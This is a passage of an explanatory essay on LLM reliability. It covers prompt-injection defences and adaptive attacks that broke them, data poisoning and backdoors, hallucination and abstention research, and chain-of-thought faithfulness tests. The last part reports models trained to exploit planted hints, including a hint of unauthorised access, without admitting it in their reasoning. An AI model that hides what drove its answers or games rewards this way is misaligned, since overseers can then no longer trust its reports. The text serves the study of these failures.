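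StruQ, short for structured queries, imitates the parameterised query. As Barach summarises it, the developer reserves marker tokens that outsiders cannot use and fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only from the section marked as the prompt. SecAlign goes further by using preference training to reward the model for ignoring injected instructions. Both methods change the model's weights but not its architecture, and the model still has to infer from context which role a word plays.

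Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the embeddings instead. Software outside the network labels every token as instruction or data. If a token is data, the model rotates its embedding by 90 degrees before the first layer, taking the numbers in pairs:

$$(a,b)\mapsto(-b,a)$$

The word "approve" now has one row of numbers as an instruction and another as data. An outsider cannot forge the label by writing a marker into a document, because the label depends on which channel the text came through. The rotation adds no parameters, and developers can build it into an existing model and then fine-tune the model. It works only where the software can identify in advance which text is data, as in an email program.

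The researchers fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of which contained attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction section or the data section and checked whether the model carried it out only when it was in the instruction section. Compared with a standard model that had markers and an explanatory prompt, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, and usefulness changed little for most models. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one injection test with text tasks and from 15.3 to 8.8 percent on the corresponding test with code. On two harder tests, it remained higher, falling from 45.6 to 28.1 percent and from 45 to 36 percent.

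Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. Its results show that a design can avoid the assumptions of their theorem and still fail often. After the first layer, the rotated rows enter the same attention sums as all the others, and nothing stops a later layer from acting on them. The models were also small and had no safety training. Adding such training to the rotation might lower the failure rates further.

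### Attackers who adapt

All these tests use attacks written in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model, and the others address prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used ample computing power to run automated methods that generate an attack, measure the result and improve the next attempt. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

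| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording of the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Wording of the prompt | 96–98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
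| Data Sentinel | Hidden test question | Every case tested |
| MELON | Comparison with a second run | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign, had a rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, a standard collection of agent tasks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent in the same setting. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

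The rates cannot be compared across rows, because the study tested each defence with the test from its original paper. They also measure how often a persistent attacker with feedback can succeed, which is much more often than a single planted sentence would. Some attackers in the study had help that a real one might lack, such as the detector's confidence score. Still, the study shows that a low rate on a fixed collection of attacks is poor evidence of security. According to the paper, a test that fails to break a defence can never prove that the defence holds.

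The detectors and the second run belong to the surrounding system, so their failure is also evidence that not every added component works. Designs that limit what the model can do, such as CaMeL, work differently and were not among the 12.

### Injection rates in system cards

Since that study, the developers of the largest models have reported much lower success rates for prompt injection in their system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5 percent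 of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 percent.

According to TechFeed, the test contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve writing code, using tools and operating a graphical interface. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It replaced an older test that the Claude models had nearly saturated, so these rates are not comparable with those of models from 2025. Anthropic also published the ranking, which its own model leads, so independent testers would need to confirm the size of the lead.

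Results also depend on the task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 percent, and safeguards outside the model reduced it only to 57.1 percent.

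The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. About 31 percent of attacks succeeded against the browser agent of Opus 4.8 before its safeguards engaged, according to VentureBeat. The improvement is large, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate for attacks on Opus 5 could still be as high as 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If safeguards outside the model were active during the test, the result describes the whole product rather than the model alone.

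Companies are difficult to compare because they publish different test results. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of task, OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on its connectors, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can improve against jailbreaks without improving equally against instructions planted by a third party.

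### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

The earlier figure of 63 percent for 100 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. The system cards contain measurements that can test this formula. The figures for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and refer to the older Gray Swan test.

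| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, probably because p is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1 percent, for which the formula gives a 63 percent success rate after 100 attempts. The actual rate would be only 43 percent, because more attempts don't help in the hard half.

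The formula can greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure. Meta SecAlign's 2 percent was correct for the attacks in the fixed test, but it did not predict the 96 percent that followed. An attacker who doesn't need to reach a particular victim can also spread attempts over many. At 0.2 percent, 10,000 planted documents would produce about 20 successes.

### Poisoned training data and leaked memories

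Data poisoning and backdoors are two other weaknesses, and both enter the model before anyone uses it. In *data poisoning*, an attacker places material in the model's training data. This can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that attackers can poison the first round of training, later fine-tuning or the feedback that shapes a model's refusals, and that each calls for different checks. Developers can record where data came from, scan it for suspicious material and test the finished model for triggers. Poisoning the documents a product retrieves while running is a separate problem, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

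A model can also memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang report that this happens especially with rare, duplicated or over-represented sequences. Even without recovering the text of a particular record, an outsider may be able to infer whether it was in the training data. Removing duplicates and personal details before training reduces the risk, though stronger privacy protection can make the model less accurate.

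Suppose the vendor of the benefits assistant had fine-tuned it on old case files. Unlike a database, the model's weights have no way to check whether a clerk has permission to see a file, so anyone who can query the model might extract part of someone else's case. If the vendor keeps the files out of training and the system loads them only when needed, ordinary access controls can protect them. Those controls will not protect secrets that a developer has written into the system prompt, which users may be able to extract.

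### People are deceived too

Defenders of LLMs can reply that people also fall for forged letters and false instructions. Offices can still rely on clerks because they limit what each clerk can do and have someone else check the important cases. On this view, a model with a low and falling rate of successful attacks could be secure enough for many jobs, even if it can never be proved perfectly secure. David C accepts part of this, since he advises organisations to manage the remaining risk and rules out LLMs only where an organisation cannot tolerate that risk.

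The comparison with people has limits. A clerk who finds "approve this application" in an applicant's letter knows that the applicant wrote it, whereas a model may treat it as the clerk's own request. Thousands of offices may also use the same model, so an attacker can reuse a working attack against all of them, and can often practise on a private account where the victims would not notice failed attempts. Clerks differ from one another, and some report suspicious letters. To quantify the comparison, researchers would have to give the same doctored files to clerks and models.

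The argument about low stakes is stronger. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year, 1 percent of them contain a hidden instruction, as in the CV study, and each instruction works with the 0.2 percent probability measured for Opus 5. The office would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one successful injection each year. If the only consequence is a wrong draft that a clerk compares with the payslip, the office can probably accept that risk. If the assistant can send files or approve payments without a clerk, even one successful injection may be unacceptable.

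## Factuality within the model: error, guessing and abstention

The benefits assistant can wrongly refuse the applicant even if nobody attacks it. Suppose the office's rules are not in the context window, so the model relies on what it learned in training and puts the child supplement at 300 euros instead of 400. It then computes a limit of 1,700 euros, compares it with her income of 1,750 euros and drafts a refusal. The arithmetic is right and the letter reads well, so a clerk who doesn't check the supplement will miss the error. In this section, "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood of this kind.

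### Where false statements come from

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, rewards it for giving high probability to whatever comes next in the training data. "The supplement is 300 euros" and "The supplement is 400 euros" are equally fluent, so only the data can favour one over the other. The model will usually learn the right figure if it appears often. If it appears once or never, the model still spreads probability over plausible amounts, and the decoding procedure picks one.

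Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors unrelated to rare facts, which arise when models repeat mistakes in their training data, get questions unlike any they were trained on, or face tasks that suit the network badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", partly because a model receives such a word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters.

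### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no LLM can be free of hallucination. They represent the real world as a function f that gives exactly one correct answer to every possible question, and an LLM as any computer program that takes a question and always finishes with an answer. By their definition, an LLM hallucinates with respect to f if it still gets at least one question wrong however much it is trained on correct examples.

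1. List all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Fill in a table with every model's answer to every question.
4. Go down the diagonal and define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer found there.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **no** | yes |
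| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer, by construction | no | yes | yes |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on. If the correct answer to each question n differs from the answers of models 0 to n, every model is wrong infinitely often. Model 5, for example, is wrong on question 5 and every question after it. The argument also works for a list of one model. Xu and colleagues infer that no LLM can eliminate its own hallucinations, for example by reasoning step by step or checking its own answers.

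The weak point is the choice of f. The proof defines the truth last and chooses it to contradict the models. It therefore shows that a given model errs in some possible world, but not that it errs about Australia's capital or the income limit. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models by saying that their formal world is part of the real one, but a function built to contradict a model need not correspond to anything people ask.

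Their remark on abstention has the same limitation. They concede that a model never hallucinates if it never answers. They argue that once it answers a question from outside its training data, it will be wrong in some formal world, but that world may not be ours.

They also name concrete tasks that take too much computation. For example, listing every string of 50 characters from a two-letter alphabet means writing out more than a quadrillion strings. These limits have little to do with errors such as invented birthdays or a misremembered supplement.

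### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it. They object that it counts the questions a model gets wrong without accounting for how often people ask them.

Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all others wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but the probability that it answers a user's question wrongly is only (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

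To prove that this is possible in general, Suzuki and colleagues use a deliberately crude algorithm. It memorises the answer to every training question below a certain length and returns an empty text for all other questions. Given enough correct examples, it will almost certainly have seen the short questions, and very long ones are rare. The probability of an error can therefore be arbitrarily low, even if no computer could calculate f.

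The method requires a huge amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about language or truth. They also assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. An attacker who looks for rare questions would violate this assumption.

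Their result is therefore a rebuttal and does not provide a method. If a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithms, and the diagonal argument does not explain it. That seems right, but it does not establish how often a model trained in the usual way will err.

### Does the theorem separate a model from a system?

Xu and colleagues conclude that LLMs should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as knowledge bases, guardrails and human control. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also concludes from the theorem that external safeguards are essential.

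That advice does not follow from the theorem, though it may be good. A product that combines a model with a database, a rule engine and a proof checker is still a computer program. If it always finishes with an answer, it can go into the table as another row, and someone can define a function that contradicts it.

Xu and colleagues deny this for models with outside knowledge. Such a model gets information about f by a route other than training examples, so they write that "Theorem 3 is inapplicable herein". They call outside knowledge a potentially effective remedy but leave open whether it works at scale. Their point holds if f is fixed before anyone builds the database, because the database can then contain the right answers. But a bare model could then have the right answers too, because Xu and colleagues require f to be computable, which means some program reproduces it exactly. The proof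 works only if f is chosen after the model and any database are built, and in that case it also applies to models with a database.

In practice, the two differ in how the right answer gets in and how easily someone can correct it. An office can, for example, change a supplement in a database in a minute. They also differ in computing time, since a solver outside the model can work on a hard problem for hours. Human review is a separate case, because the theorem covers only computer programs.

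### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a more informative result, a hallucination rate. It starts from calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. For a calibrated language model, statements generated with a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

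No rule can predict arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all statements of such facts in future text never appeared in the training data, a calibrated model has to reserve about half its probability for statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the plausible false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that half goes to false statements.

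Nobody can observe directly how many facts are missing from the data, but statisticians have a good estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It is the share of facts in the sample that appear exactly once. Writing this share as M and the number of training documents as n, Kalai and Vempala prove that for at least 99 percent of possible training sets

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;M-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

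The last two terms are tiny when false statements greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The proof also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same mathematics, makes explicit that the hallucination rate is bounded both above and below, so a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate of the missing facts.

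Kalai and Vempala note that their bound does not explain errors in arithmetic or other rule-based matters, or errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. The titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so chatbots' notorious invented references must have some other cause, perhaps the network's limited capacity. There is also no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its context. The bound applies only to calibrated models, and fine-tuning can reduce hallucinations by making the model less calibrated.

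### Generating a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compare generating text with an easier task, which is to look at a finished statement and judge whether it is valid. The test for this task contains valid statements and randomly chosen errors in equal parts. Their main inequality for a pretrained model is

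$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err_iiv is the error rate on the "is it valid?" test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from using the model's own probabilities as the judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of all errors, those errors make up at least 10 percent of what the model generates, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge also wrongly rejects 10 percent of valid text, a calibrated model must place about 10 percent of its output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output consists of further errors, because valid statements are few and each has a low probability there. The model's output therefore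 contains about 20 percent errors, twice the judge's 10 percent error rate on the evenly mixed test.

For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no pattern connects names to dates. In this setting, the bound comes back to the share of facts that appear once:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

If a share s = 20 percent of N = 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18 percent wrong. With a million examples, this minimum falls to about 8 percent because the third term is larger.

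Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are inevitable only in pretrained models. A program that answers questions from a stored list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Their inequality implies that such a program is a badly calibrated model of language, but users of an assistant have no reason to mind that. The example shows that an assistant without hallucinations is mathematically possible, but it does not show how to train one, because the program is closer to a database than to an LLM.

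### Why models keep guessing

Fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

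They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although the 2025 preprint prints it as 2 in a list of examples. Suppose the model is 60 percent confident that the supplement is 300 euros. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess gains 0.6 points on average. Under the penalty, it has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent confidence it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

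Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that the best-known benchmarks should do the same, because another specialised hallucination test would not change what developers compete on. If the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every level of caution, and developers do not have to guess how much caution the graders want.

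The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May. The mathematics of the incentive to guess is simple and hard to dispute. How far grading explains the behaviour of actual models is an empirical question, because developers also train on human feedback and their own private tests.

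### Results without web search

A test of the model alone has to make it answer from memory, without web search.

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests models on 4,326 short factual questions, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the code for the *Nature* paper. A second model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty. In 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compared two of the company's small models on this test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures were 22, 26 and 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right only 46 percent of the time.

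More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to the paper that introduced the test (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025), an LLM agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them. The company presents it as a test of recall, though its description does not explicitly rule out web search.

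Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as neutral. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. The error rates in the table are the percentage correct minus this score. The scoring is equivalent to the penalty of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

| Model and date of scores | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
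|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026 | At most 66% | At most 12% | At least 22% |

The accuracy of Claude 4.1 Opus comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The limits for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its main score of 54, the highest in Artificial Analysis' autumn ranking, and from its absence among the top three for accuracy, where third place stood at 66 percent. Fable 5.1 scored 46. Google's model therefore leads because it makes fewer errors, not because it answers more questions correctly. The Fable 5.1 entry is labelled with a "fallback", which apparently means that another model answers some requests, so its score may not come from one model alone.

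Errors have become less frequent, but most of the progress has been in knowledge. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, the share of correct answers rose by 32 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers fell by 9. With a stricter threshold of t = 0.75, where each wrong answer loses three points, Fable 5.1 would score about 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 points out of 100, barely more than a model that declined every question. Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 30. Both might do better if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

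Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The Decoder reported a rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. This means that when the model lacked the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining, not that 88 percent of all its answers were false. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69 percent. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, but this very small model presumably declined to answer most questions.

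### How well models know when to abstain

A useful abstention depends on the model telling what it knows from what it doesn't. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026, first with a forced choice among four answers and then with "I don't know" as an option. For every model, the option lowered overall accuracy and raised accuracy among the questions it chose to answer. GPT-6 Astra answered only a small number. The two measures are linked by

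$$\text{overall accuracy}=\text{share answered}\times\text{accuracy when answering}$$

A model that answers 20 percent of the questions and gets 90 percent of those right has an overall accuracy of 18 percent. Guessing blindly among four options would yield 25 percent. For questions about recent events that the training data can hardly contain, the model that abstains is still better to consult than one that guesses.

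*KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar contrast between two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8 percent of the people, places and things in the test correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30 percent and Gemma on 58.7 percent, because Llama abstained far more often. Models can also abstain too often, as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did when they declined about half of the questions.

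Other tests show that the wording of a question affects whether a model uses what it knows. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. The models wrongly said yes in 16.2 percent of cases when asked whether such a concept existed, but made up an explanation in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. They evidently had some of the knowledge they needed to decline. The rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3. Models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

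*HalluHard* (2026) found that models are more likely to abstain on invented items than on obscure real ones. This is awkward for an office, where the difficult questions concern real rules that the model has only partly learned. The study also found that models abstain much more in short answers than in long open-ended ones, so short-answer tests may make a product that drafts whole letters look better than it is.

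### The best case for the model alone

Defenders of using the model alone can point out that none of these theoretical results sets a minimum error rate for a model that may abstain. The statistical bound concerns arbitrary facts that appear once. But a benefits rule appears in the law, on official websites and in advice leaflets, and comparing 1,750 with 1,800 follows rules that a network can learn. Recall scores have also risen quickly within a year.

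Reasoning text removes some errors caused by how the network works. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out first. But reasoning can't supply a fact missing from the weights, and *HalluHard* found that the effect of reasoning on abstention varies from model to model.

Models also contain usable signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answer is true. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used such signals to train six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to abstain. It reports that this worked about as well as training on a dataset with labelled correct answers. The study tested each model on 700 questions about people and things absent from the development data, so the models could not rely on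 memorising which questions to decline. It trained each version only once, and it is unclear whether the method works as well in much larger models.

The confidence a model needs before answering depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a correct figure from memory saves the clerk two minutes of looking it up, while a wrongful refusal takes two hours on appeal. The loss is 60 times the gain, so the confidence threshold t satisfies t/(1 − t) = 60, and the model should answer only if it is more than about 98 percent confident. At that threshold, a small miscalibration matters a great deal. If the model is right in only 95 percent of the cases where it reports 99 percent confidence, the office loses time on average by relying on it.

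Calibration has another limit, which better training on the same data cannot remove. Kalai and Vempala assume an unchanging world, but benefit rates change. If the supplement was 300 euros until last year, most of the training text may still give the old amount. The model could be 99 percent confident in that figure, pass the office's threshold and refuse the applicant. Its confidence would correctly reflect what people had written about the supplement. To give the new amount, the model would need further training or the updated figure in its context window.

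## Explanation within the model: stated reasons and internal mechanisms

Suppose the assistant drafts a refusal for the applicant who earns 1,750 euros, giving as the reason that her payslips do not show a regular income. The actual cause may be the supplement the model recalled incorrectly, the child it missed or the instruction hidden in her file. The letter would sound equally plausible in each case. If she believes it, she will send more payslips, which will not help her.

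Without outside components, a clerk can look for the actual cause of a model's decision by reading what the model writes about it. A specialist can instead study the calculation inside the network, an approach Atakishiyev and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability.

### How a stated reason can miss the cause

A model can state its reasons after or before its answer. If the clerk asks for a reason afterwards, the network continues a text that already contains the refusal, and training has made a plausible justification the likely continuation. The network can use the numbers it computed for the earlier tokens, but ordinary training doesn't require the justification to describe them correctly.

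Reasoning text that comes before the answer, called a chain of thought, is more likely to have caused it than an explanation written afterward, because the reasoning is in the context window when the network computes the answer. But the original prompt is also in the context window, and the answer's attention sums include both. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change the answer directly, without appearing in the reasoning.

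Altering a model's reasoning can show how much it influences the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in a decisive step, that step probably did not produce it. The influence of the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, reasoning also became less faithful as models grew larger and more capable.

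### Planting a cue

The most common test of faithfulness plants a cue whose influence the researchers can measure. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they read its reasoning to see whether it mentions relying on the hint. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning admits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

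Suppose a hint changes the answer to 300 of 1,000 questions, and the stated reasoning cites the hint's influence in 75 of those 300. The score is 25 percent. It excludes the other 700 questions because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling. In one, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, given the answer and left to decide whether to use it.

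Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and R1 in 39 percent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Unfaithful reasoning was on average substantially longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Faithfulness also tended to be lower on harder questions.

The researchers then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report it more fully. Faithfulness at first rose by 63 percent of its starting level on one test and 41 percent on another. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28 percent on the first test or 20 percent on the second.

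Another experiment rewarded models during training for wrong answers that agreed with a planted hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. For example, if a question asked which of four things increases cancer risk and the hint pointed to "fish", a model might argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

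Anthropic points out that these were contrived quizzes with a limited range of hints. The questions were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might need to write down each step, which would make it hard to leave out what it relied on. That is a reasonable hope for long calculations, but a benefits decision mostly consists of finding three numbers and comparing two, so a model could easily make it without the reasoning it displays.

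### Measurements on more models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. In the table, the 2025 figures are Anthropic's and the 2026 figures are Young's.

| Year | Hints | Model | Reasoning that admits the hint |
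|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All kinds | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| 2025 | All kinds | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| 2026 | All kinds | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest) | 39.7% |
| 2026 | All kinds | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest) | 89.9% |
| 2026 | User suggests an answer | All 12 | 53.9% |
| 2026 | Model's own earlier answer | All 12 | 35.5% |

The model's family and training method predicted faithfulness better than its size did, so developers can apparently improve it. Even the most faithful model left out the hint in about one case in ten.

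The two studies are hard to compare because judgments differ on whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A different method could therefore change the percentages and even how the models rank.

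Young also searched for words that refer to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. He takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search isn't enough to establish this, because final answers are usually shorter and reasoning may mention a hint only to dismiss it. The gap still matters to an applicant, because she gets the letter but not the reasoning, and many vendors show their customers only a summary of the reasoning.

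How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The results for helpful hints are harder to interpret, since a model that gives the right answer may have found it without the hint.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary benchmark questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and support each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but the study did not find them entirely faithful.

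*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the usual scoring on the grounds that reasoning can be faithful without putting the hint into words, so a missing mention does not prove that the stated steps played no part. It also notes the opposite error, in which the reasoning mentions a hint in a final check although the hint had no influence. Its experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large reasoning models. The distinction is sound, but it would not help the applicant much. If the letter describes her payslips correctly but leaves out the planted sentence that changed the decision, she can't contest the decision on the right ground.

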